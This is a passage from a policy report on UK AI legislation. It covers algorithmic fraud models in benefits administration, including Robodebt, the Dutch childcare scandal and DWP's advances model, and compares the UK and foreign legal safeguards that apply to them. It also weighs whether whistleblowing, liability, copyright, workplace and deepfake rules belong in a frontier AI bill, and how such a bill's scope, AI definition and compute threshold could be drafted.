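The model scores 20,000 current claims and flags 1,000 as possible fraud. The council suspends payments on those claims until an officer has checked them. Officers find that 250 of the claims are wrong. The other 750 claimants have done nothing wrong, but may be late with their rent because their payments were suspended.

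A narrow bill would change nothing here, because the council is not a frontier developer and nobody is at risk of a catastrophe. Lord Holmes's broad bill would probably not bind the council either, but the human rights committee's proposals would, and they might require it to get approval before using the model.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Two foreign governments have done serious damage with simple software. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

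A person who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The scheme would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, when the person had earned nothing. Claimants then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Existing law already forbade the scheme, but it ran for more than four years.

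The Dutch tax authority began using a model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications for risk. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but did not learn why the model had picked them. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model was only part of the cause, since officials also ran group fraud investigations by hand and applied the repayment rules harshly.

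Neither case involved frontier AI. The Dutch model was a modest classifier, and Robodebt's calculations were mostly division. A law that covers only "AI" could miss Robodebt because it followed a fixed formula and did not learn anything.

### The fraud model that DWP uses

DWP's own model is a more careful version of the council's. It scores requests for advances, which are loans to new Universal Credit claimants who cannot wait for their first payment. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff review every request the model flags and make the decision themselves. They do not see a score or know that the model flagged the case, and their cases include some low-risk requests. This should make staff less likely to defer to the software than the Dutch officials were.

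DWP has also published fairness figures in its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The model was 2.9 times better than random selection at finding requests that staff later rejected as fraudulent. But it was 2.8 times as likely to flag people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be right.

Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from the younger group and staff reject half of them. The other 50 people were flagged wrongly. At these ratios, the model would flag 280 of every 10,000 requests from the older group, and staff would reject 29% of those, or about 81. About 199 older people would have been flagged wrongly, about four times as many as in the younger group.

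Wrongly flagged people typically faced a one-day delay, much milder than the council's suspension. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it. A larger concern is that DWP could measure only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Nobody outside the department can say whether the model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities worse.

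The model was also 2.27 times as likely to flag non-UK nationals as UK nationals, although staff rejected about the same share of flagged requests from both groups. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, looked into this and said in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied that nationality was not an input and that DWP's safeguards worked, but it relied partly on classified information. A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag groups at different rates, because other facts about a claim can be closely related to nationality.

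### What British law already requires

UK government policy requires departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that falls within the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The record describes what the tool does, why the department uses it and how staff oversee it. The government published the standard in November 2021, but Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords in December 2024 that he could find only nine records. The number had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Making the policy mandatory for central departments and many of the bodies they fund evidently helped raise the number.

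The standard is only a recommendation for councils, so the council in the example does not have to publish anything. A record can also leave out a lot. DWP withheld 17 entries in its record for the advances model, citing an exemption in freedom of information law that protects law enforcement. Fraudsters could exploit a list of the model's inputs, but it is hard to see how they could exploit its version number.

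MPs have trouble getting figures too. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between protected groups. In its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick existing claims for review.

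The rules on automated decisions do have legal force. They are in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which was also part of the copyright fight, and they came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They apply to private companies as well as public bodies. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

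The safeguards apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on somebody and no person is meaningfully involved in making it. The organization must then do four things:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

The council's automatic suspensions probably meet this test. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If no person is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it is an automated decision, whatever a doctor does afterwards. By the same reasoning, stopping a payment is a decision even if an officer reviews the claim three weeks later.

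The council could avoid the safeguards by having an officer consider each flag before it stopped the money. That would be an improvement if the officer really considered the case. But the regulator has found that organizations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently, according to its assessment of its draft guidance (ICO, 2026). Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect. Both Houses must approve them, but a government with a large majority could use this power to loosen a rule that binds its own departments.

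Equality law applies whether or not a person is involved in a decision. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The council would have the same problem if it bought or built a model and never tested it for bias.

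Courts can apply administrative law even to a simple automated calculation. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in a case brought by four single mothers. Their employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend, so Universal Credit's automated system sometimes counted two months' wages in one month and cut their benefit. The court held that DWP's refusal to fix this was irrational.

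These cases show that existing law is strong once a case reaches court. But a claimant normally has to apply for judicial review within three months, and the 750 people in the example would first have to find out that a model had flagged them. In August 2020 the Home Office dropped a tool for sorting visa applications after two campaign groups brought a legal challenge. Without groups like these, it might still be using the tool.

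### Lord Clement-Jones's bill

In the UK Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones has tried since 2021 to turn these scattered rules into a general duty. His latest bill, the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, has no compute threshold and would cover any "system, tool or statistical model" that a public authority uses to inform, recommend or make a decision about people who use its services.

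Before using a system, an authority would have to carry out an impact assessment that included outside scrutiny and a test for bias, and publish it within 30 days. It would also have to publish a transparency record, enter the system on a public register and arrange to give affected people a personal explanation. Staff would need training and the power to overrule the system. The system would have to keep logs, usually for five years, showing whether staff had followed its recommendation. People could take disputes to an independent service.

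| Stage in the council example | Narrow bill | Existing law | Lord Clement-Jones's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Nothing | Regard for equality; a data protection assessment if the risk is high | Published impact assessment with a test for bias |
| Informing the public | Nothing | Privacy notice | Public register and transparency record |
| After a flag | Nothing | Four safeguards, if no person is meaningfully involved | Personal explanation in every case |
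| Challenge | Nothing | Benefit appeal, complaint to the regulator, or court | Independent dispute service as well |

Of the additions, the explanation helps the 750 claimants most, because it does not depend on whether an officer was involved. The logs matter almost as much. If officers followed the model in 995 of 1,000 cases, a court or journalist could use the logs to question whether they were exercising any judgment of their own.

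The bill exempts systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas" if staff could do the calculation by hand and fully understand it. Australian ministers could have argued that this exemption covered Robodebt. The bill also names no regulator to enforce its duties, and it extends only to England and Wales.

In the Lords debate (Hansard, 2024), the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose supported the bill's aims but thought its definition too broad. He preferred one that covered only autonomous and adaptive systems, which would have excluded Robodebt even more clearly. He also objected that the bill would require a new assessment for every update, when systems often change daily. The bill requires one only when a system's functionality or scope changes. That may be too lax, since retraining a fraud model can change whom it flags without changing its function.

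Peers made no amendments, and the bill went to the Commons on 7 February 2025. It had not become law when the session ended in spring 2026.

### Rules in other countries

Lord Clement-Jones modelled his bill on a Canadian directive that has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a department automates a decision, it answers a long questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The duties increase with the level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The directive is internal government policy, so it is in force even though AIDA never passed. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired a panel advising the British government on digital services, told peers that she understood the Canadian rules had been "very heavy and difficult" to implement. Lord Clement-Jones called them "perfectly practical", but neither gave figures.

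The United States also governs federal use of AI through policy. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects, so a fraud flag that only prompts a review might not count. The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply, unless they grant a waiver. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. The two memoranda replaced a pair the Biden administration had issued the year before.

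Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, began as a broad bill with heavy duties on businesses. Legislators removed most of those duties but kept several rules for government. State agencies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and may not score people on their social behaviour. The duty to disclose would probably not help a claimant screened by a fraud model in the background, because the claimant never interacts with the model.

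The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify the national authority. This duty would cover the council's model once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems begin.

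### The case for leaving government out

Baroness Jones, then the minister, told the Lords in 2024 that the government had deliberately made its transparency standard mandatory by policy so that it could test and improve the standard. Ministers can change a policy in weeks, and they can put conditions in a contract without legislation. If the Department for Work and Pensions refused to buy software it could not inspect, suppliers would have a strong reason to allow inspection.

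The increase from nine records to 125 supports this argument. Australia's experience is less encouraging. Its government has required agencies to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to locate or contain little useful information. Policy is also weak because a new government can replace it as quickly as the last one wrote it, as the American memoranda show.

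A statute can also leave room for change. Lord Clement-Jones's bill fixes the duty to carry out an assessment but lets ministers set the assessment's form by regulations. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, which is slower than rewriting guidance, but ministers could not simply drop the duty.

Slower adoption has drawbacks too. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025–26 through fraud and error. If a better model cut that by 1%, it would save £67 million a year, so delaying it six months for an assessment would lose about £34 million. Delay could also hurt claimants. DWP used to make every new claimant attend an appointment before it paid an advance, and the model is one reason it no longer has to.

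The savings so far are much smaller. In a letter to MPs, DWP said the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department believes its controls as a whole have deterred far more fraud. The National Audit Office also found that DWP had overpaid £62 million in a year because it did not account for other benefits that claimants were receiving, although these were in its own records. DWP could fix this without AI, so requiring an impact assessment for AI would not delay it.

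The last objection is that a separate bill would work better. Departments might resist clauses that bind them, which could delay rules on frontier models. A data protection bill could include the same duties, just as the 2025 Act included the rules on automated decisions. This plan is reasonable if ministers commit to it, but they had the opportunity in the 2025 Act and loosened the rules instead. Legislators can also keep rules for government when they cut a bill down, as they did in Texas, though the rules kept there were mild.

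Britain has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which applies to public bodies and to companies acting for them but gives countries more discretion over other companies (A&O Shearman, *UK AI policy developments and where next?*, 2024). A government that wanted to ratify the convention would therefore have to examine its own departments' use of AI first.

### Frontier models in government offices

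Frontier AI and everyday government software are becoming harder to tell apart. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes a British tool that uses GPT models to draft fraud risk assessments. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its website, starting with advice for job seekers.

Suppose the council replaces its small model with an agent, built on a frontier model, that reads a claimant's documents and drafts a decision. A narrow bill would then apply to the frontier model's developer, but the tests it requires would cover weapons and loss of control, not whether the agent misreads payslips.

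Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, also pointed out in the 2024 debate that a large language model can give different answers to the same question, and that companies regularly withdraw old versions. If a claimant appealed a year later, the council might be unable to run the same model again to find out what had happened. He wanted the government to fund models of its own. Keeping full logs would be much cheaper, and would at least preserve what the agent had read and written.

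Lord Clement-Jones's bill modestly links the two subjects. Clause 8 forbids authorities to use systems they cannot properly assess, and requires them to make suppliers disclose tests of any foundation model inside the product. Suppliers would also have to submit systems to AISI on request. A narrow bill could include this clause without regulating the rest of public-sector AI. It could require frontier developers to give public buyers their test results and warn them about serious incidents. The council itself would still have to test the agent on benefit claims.

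### How to test the arguments

Ministers could settle much of this with a trial. They could recruit 40 councils that plan to use fraud models and randomly choose 20 to follow the main duties in Lord Clement-Jones's bill for a year. An independent body would record how long each council took to start using its model, how many innocent people it flagged, how long their payments stopped and how many won appeals. If the duties added a few weeks and clearly reduced wrongful suspensions, the argument about slow adoption would be weak. If they added six months and error rates stayed the same, ministers would be right to prefer guidance.

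DWP could provide some evidence sooner by publishing results for the retrained advances model and by collecting enough data to test for disparities by disability and race. If the gap between age groups has closed, that would suggest a department can correct its own software once it publishes the figures. If the gap has not closed, or if DWP stops publishing, the case for a legal duty would be much stronger.

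## Copyright, liability, whistleblowing and other candidates for the package

Campaigners and politicians want AI laws to cover at least six more subjects: whistleblowers, liability, copyright, AI at work, deepfakes and child safety, and computing power for researchers. Four questions help judge whether a subject belongs in the same bill as duties on frontier developers.

- Does it need a statute, or could ministers do it with a budget or an order?
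- Do the frontier duties work worse without it?
- Does it share their definitions and regulator, or would the bill have to set up a second scheme?
- Would it fare better in another bill?

A levy to fund a frontier regulator does well on these questions. It needs an Act, the regulator can't work without money, and the bill already defines the firms that would pay. The results for the six subjects are more mixed, and people can reasonably dispute some of the answers in this table.

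| Subject | Needs a statute? | Frontier duties worse without it? | Shared definitions and regulator? | Better in another bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Probably not |
| Liability | Yes | Somewhat | Partly | Yes, for most of it |
| Copyright | Yes | No | Only the firms overlap | Yes |
| AI at work | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deepfakes and child safety | Yes | No | Slightly | Yes |
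| Research computing | No | Slightly | No | It needs a budget |

### Whistleblower protection

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that American law protects private-sector employees mostly when they report something illegal, while many of the dangers of frontier AI are still legal. The paper favours Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

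Duties on frontier AI developers rely on insiders because developers write their own incident reports, and a regulator can't easily tell what they have left out. METR notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes whistleblower protections alongside testing and security. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps.

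British law already protects whistleblowers more broadly than most American law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and it voids contract terms that forbid such reports. A frontier bill that required developers to report incidents would automatically widen this protection, because an employee who revealed an unreported incident would be exposing a breach of a legal obligation, which the Act also covers.

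Workers also qualify for protection more easily if they report to a body on an official list. Ministers can add a body by statutory instrument, as they did in 2026 for the regulator of private security guards, according to the Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*. They could do the same for a new frontier regulator. The best reason to leave whistleblowing out of the bill is that existing law and a short order would provide much of the protection AI staff need. Special rules would also give them rights that workers at a chemical plant lack.

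Some gaps would remain. An employee who warns that a model might hack another company's computers may not qualify for protection, because a hack that no person intended may not be a crime and may not endanger anyone's health. Many frontier researchers work in California, where British employment law generally does not protect them.

The wording of California's SB 53 limits its whistleblower protections. The law protects warnings of danger only if the risk is catastrophic. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed who was eligible. The final text protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on other laws. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants Grassley's bill to protect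 people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

A British frontier bill could cover most of this in a few clauses, using its existing definitions of a developer and an incident. Adding the protections to another bill may be quicker in Congress, where Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons have proposed nearly the same ones as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

### Liability and redress

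A liability clause would make it easier for an injured person to win compensation from the company that built an AI system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants people to have effective redress, and objects that developers can pass liability on to their customers.

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. But Parliament wrote that Act for physical goods, and it is unclear whether the Act covers software used online. If it does not, the patient has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused the injury, and all the records that might show this belong to the developer.

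The EU has changed its product law to deal with this problem. From 9 December 2026, its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not discrimination, so it does not help a job applicant whom a biased program rejects.

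Liability gives developers a reason to be careful beyond what a regulator demands. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. For example, a developer worth £20 billion might release a model with a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most £200 million. A £500 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for the country but not for the developer. Testing duties and a power to stop a release are meant for this situation, and they would work even if Parliament did not change the law of compensation.

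The best argument for leaving liability out of an AI bill is that the problem is wider than AI. A fault in ordinary accounting software can also ruin a business, and if AI had separate liability rules, courts would have to decide which programs counted as AI. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987 since 2025, partly because of digital products.

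Other legislators have separated the subjects. The EU's AI Act is broad but leaves out liability, and the European Commission gave up on a separate AI liability directive in 2025. In the United States, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers on the same day that a senior Senate Democrat published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

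A frontier bill could still include a narrow right to sue a developer whose breach of its safety duties causes injury. British courts are reluctant to infer such a right, so Parliament would have to state it.

### Copyright in training data

Musicians, authors and publishers want AI developers to disclose which works they trained on and to pay for them. Their allies in the House of Lords have fought to make disclosure a legal duty. The government's promise to deal with copyright in its AI bill probably helped delay the bill.

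Commercial developers in Britain generally need permission to copy protected works for training, though an exception covers non-commercial research. In its 2024 consultation, the government preferred a wider exception that would have let developers use any work unless its owner opted out. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to Osborne Clarke, and the government no longer prefers the opt-out plan. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, say creators feared AI companies would use their work without payment and then compete with them.

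Two official documents followed on 18 March 2026. One, the UK government's impact assessment *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), could only illustrate the likely costs and benefits of each option and asked for more evidence. DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) points out that neither document changes the law or proposes specific changes.

Existing law also has little effect on training abroad. Breese reports that Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A duty to disclose training data for any model sold in Britain would avoid this problem, but would need an Act.

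However, it would do almost nothing for frontier safety. Songwriters need to know who owns the work in a model's training data. A regulator checking whether a model can help make a virus might ask whether the data included virology papers, but has no need to know who owns them. Copyright and frontier safety also need different thresholds, because a music generator trained with a ten-thousandth of a frontier model's computing power can still imitate a songwriter's whole catalogue. Intellectual property officials and the courts also understand licensing far better than people who test models for hacking skills do.

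The EU's AI Act is the best counterexample, because the AI Office supervises both the Act's copyright duties and its safety duties. A company might prefer to deal with one office. But the Act requires only a summary of training data, which is much less than a full list of works, and its copyright duties don't cover payment, which is the harder argument in Britain.

Including copyright rules in a frontier bill could also increase opposition from Washington. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI in its copyright case against The New York Times (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). American officials who might accept British safety tests could therefore object to the bill because of its licensing rules.

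### AI at work

Proposals for a separate law on AI at work predate the current argument over frontier bills. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights)* (2023) records a backbencher's attempt to introduce one in May 2023. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, later commissioned a full draft, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, from the barristers Allen and Masters.

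The TUC bill applies when an employer uses AI to make or support a decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on a worker or jobseeker. For example, a warehouse might want software to score its staff and recommend whom to dismiss. Before using it, the warehouse would have to assess the risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights. If the warehouse had a recognized union, it would have to start consulting the union at least a month beforehand and consult it again every year. The warehouse would also have to keep a register of such systems.

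A worker facing dismissal could demand a personal explanation and have a human reconsider the decision. If the employer had relied on the software unfairly, the dismissal would be automatically unfair. An employment tribunal would hear the case, and the loser would not normally have to pay the winner's costs.

In a discrimination claim, the employer would have to prove that the system was not biased. An employer that neither built nor modified the system would have a defence if it had audited the system thoroughly before use. This rewards careful employers, but it could leave a worker who has suffered discrimination with nobody to claim from, unless the law also makes the developer liable.

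Workers can already use equality law, unfair dismissal law and the data protection safeguards that apply when no person is meaningfully involved in a decision. The TUC bill would add advance consultation, and its other protections would apply even when a manager makes the final decision.

These are substantial rights, but a frontier bill is a poor place for them. The scoring software may be a simple program, and the tribunals that would enforce the rights have no role in testing frontier models. The draft also includes a right to disconnect from work, which would matter just as much in an office without AI. An employment bill would suit these rights better, though it might not include them, since Parliament passed the long Employment Rights Act 2025 without a scheme of this kind.

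### Deepfakes and child safety

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) already covers the worst uses of image generators. Its opening parts deal with antisocial behaviour, fly-tipping and people who organize begging, but later parts contain offences that supporters of a broad AI bill could easily have asked for.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to have or supply AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse material, which were previously legal (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). It also bans "nudification" tools and gives companies 48 hours from notification to remove intimate images shared without consent (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026).

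The law on chatbots is less settled. Ofcom had indicated that the Online Safety Act probably covered AI-generated content, according to the law firm Clyde & Co, but doubts remained. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services, including chatbots, but they must make regulations to impose those duties. Osborne Clarke describes this as a power to amend the earlier Act. Supporters of a broad bill can fairly object that the power does not protect users by itself, but they would gain more by pressing ministers to use it than by asking Parliament to grant it again.

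In *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport promises further child safety legislation, which would require technology companies to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on devices and platforms. Ministers also planned to consult on digital replicas and a possible new right over one's own likeness, which could help adults whose voices or faces are copied for non-sexual purposes.

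A bill on frontier models would miss much of the problem because abusers can adapt a small open model and run it at home. The subjects overlap mainly in testing, where a developer that checks whether its model would help with weapons can also check how it responds to a distressed teenager.

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of American groups called for binding standards and independent audits for advanced AI as a minimum. It listed whistleblower protection and child chatbot rules among other measures that deserved attention. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, signed the letter. Its support suggests that a group can care a great deal about a subject without insisting that the first bill cover it.

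### Public computing power for research

University researchers who want to study large models often lack the chips to run them. A public computing cluster would give them access, and could let people outside AI companies repeat safety tests. California's Scott Wiener included plans for one in both of his frontier AI bills.

Britain has built such machines without an AI Act. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. If researchers used them all at 40% efficiency, training one model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about a year and a half. That is too slow to keep up with the leading companies, but testing and modifying finished models takes far less computing.

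Governments can easily withdraw money for these projects. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and in June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a machine there. An Act that merely mentioned a cluster would not have prevented the cut. A bill could usefully add a right for independent researchers to study frontier models, because even researchers with plenty of chips can't examine a model that its developer keeps private.

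### When people rank the harms differently

The four questions favour subjects that support frontier duties, because they treat those duties as the core of the bill. Someone who thinks discrimination at work does more damage than a possible catastrophe would put workplace rights at the core instead. Liability would then move up the list, because a worker's rights are worth less if neither the employer nor the developer has to pay. A duty on developers to give employers bias test results would also move up, and protection for staff at frontier companies would become optional.

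People can also agree on the ranking but disagree about what Parliament will do next. Copyright probably belongs in an intellectual property bill, but a novelist has little reason to wait for one that ministers have not promised. Peers used the data bill for copyright in 2025 because it was the bill before Parliament, and an MP who doubts there will be another chance might sensibly use a frontier bill the same way. Ministers could weaken that argument by publishing a draft copyright bill before they introduce one on frontier safety.

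## Drafting an AI bill

The drafter of an AI bill largely settles its scope before Parliament sees it, and that scope affects whether an MP could, for example, add copyright provisions to a bill on frontier AI. The drafter then has to define AI, choose a threshold and decide how much to leave to ministers. Most of these tasks get harder as the bill gets broader, though some get easier.

### Scope and the long title

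*Handling a Bill in Parliament*, the guidance for the lawyers who write government bills, explains how officials work out a bill's scope. A bill with one topic can be amended only on that topic, and a bill with two clearly defined topics can probably be amended only on those two. If a bill has three or more, officials treat them as examples of a wider subject, and MPs can propose amendments on anything within it. A minister who adds rules for councils and money for regulators to a bill on frontier AI may therefore allow MPs to propose amendments on most of AI policy.

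A bill's length makes little difference to its scope. In a ruling recorded in Hansard (1977), the Speaker held that the huge Scotland and Wales Bill had only one underlying purpose. A short bill can leave very little room for amendment. Bush (2019) describes how the deputy speaker rejected amendments to the bill for a general election on 12 December 2019 that would have given 16-year-olds the vote and held a referendum on EU membership. The only amendment he found in scope would have moved the election to 9 December.

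A bill's long title is the sentence at the top that states its purposes. According to the *Long title* section of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, it should cover everything in the bill, but the phrase "for connected purposes" lets the drafter leave minor related matters out of the title. The clauses determine the bill's scope, so a broad title cannot widen a narrow bill. The two titles below are invented examples for bills whose clauses match them.

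- **Narrow:** A Bill to require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to assess, reduce and report severe risks from those models; and for connected purposes.
- **Broad:** A Bill to regulate the development, supply and use of artificial intelligence; to establish an AI Authority; to make provision about automated decisions; and for connected purposes.

| Amendment | In scope of the narrow bill? | In scope of the broad bill? |
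|---|---|---|
| Raise the maximum fine for frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers at those developers | Probably | Yes |
| Make developers disclose the copyright works they train on | Probably not | Probably |
| Make councils explain benefit decisions | No | Yes |
| Ban apps that make fake nude images | No | Probably |
| Give small firms a tax break for buying AI | No | Probably not |

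These answers apply the guidance to invented bills, and officials could disagree with some of them. The Commons can also vote to let a committee consider matters closely related to a bill's purpose.

A minister explained in Hansard (1999) that officials advise the House of Lords on whether an amendment is relevant, but the House itself decides. A narrow title would therefore give a frontier AI bill less protection from unrelated amendments in the Lords than in the Commons. The bill is most likely to need that protection in the Lords, because peers led the fight over copyright in 2025.

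### Defining AI

Lord Holmes's bill defines AI as technology for "programming or training" software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A camera that reads number plates and opens a car park barrier arguably does all of this, in which case the bill would require the car park's owner to have an AI officer.

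SB 53 starts with a definition nearly as wide but, according to AGORA's text, narrows it in steps. An AI model counts as a foundation model only if its developer trained it on broad data for general use, and as a frontier model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP. The first step excludes the car park camera. A broad bill cannot use these steps, because it is meant to cover small, specialized software. Its drafter could instead define the decisions that matter, such as refusing someone a job or a benefit, and cover any software that materially influences them, even simple arithmetic like Robodebt's.

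"Frontier AI" has the opposite problem, because what it covers changes with each new model. Suppose a company has one of the best models in March, and a rival releases a much better one in April. The company might no longer have any duties, although its model is as good at hacking as before. If the Act instead covered any model as capable as the best on a fixed date, it would soon cover most new models.

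The UK government's 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, warned that highly capable systems with a narrow purpose might eventually need their own rules. A model built only to design proteins could be dangerous, but a definition limited to general-purpose AI would leave it out.

### Choosing a threshold

By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It gave estimates above California's threshold of 10^26 for only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and called the Claude figure speculative. It could not give a figure for some other leading models.

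Both thresholds will cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

| Test | What it would miss | What it would wrongly catch |
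|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Efficient models and specialized biology models | Models far behind the leaders, such as GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | The same, plus more models close behind the leaders | Little in 2025, but increasingly many older models |
| More than $100 million in training cost | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024 that cost a few tens of millions | A weak model from a company that overpaid for chips |
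| More than $500 million in company revenue | A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet | Any large company, unless the law also tests the model |

Efficient models are the hardest problem for a compute threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best available reasoning model. The published size and training data of R1's base model suggest that training it took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Because better data and designs can make a model more capable without more computation, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as a first filter.

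New York's legislature originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final law drops the cost test and uses revenue to identify large developers. A revenue test spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A law that combined the EU's threshold with California's revenue test would probably put the Saudi oil company Aramco under its heavier duties, because Epoch AI estimates that Aramco's Metabrain model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

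Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so with an error of that size, the model could be on either side of California's threshold. A bill with a compute threshold needs to require developers to declare their training compute and penalize them for lying about it.

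A compute threshold that moves with the largest model would go out of date more slowly than a fixed one. If a law covered models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the time, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests that about 15 new models would qualify each year, though this estimate is very uncertain. Developers don't know how much compute their rivals use, so the regulator would have to publish the threshold each year.

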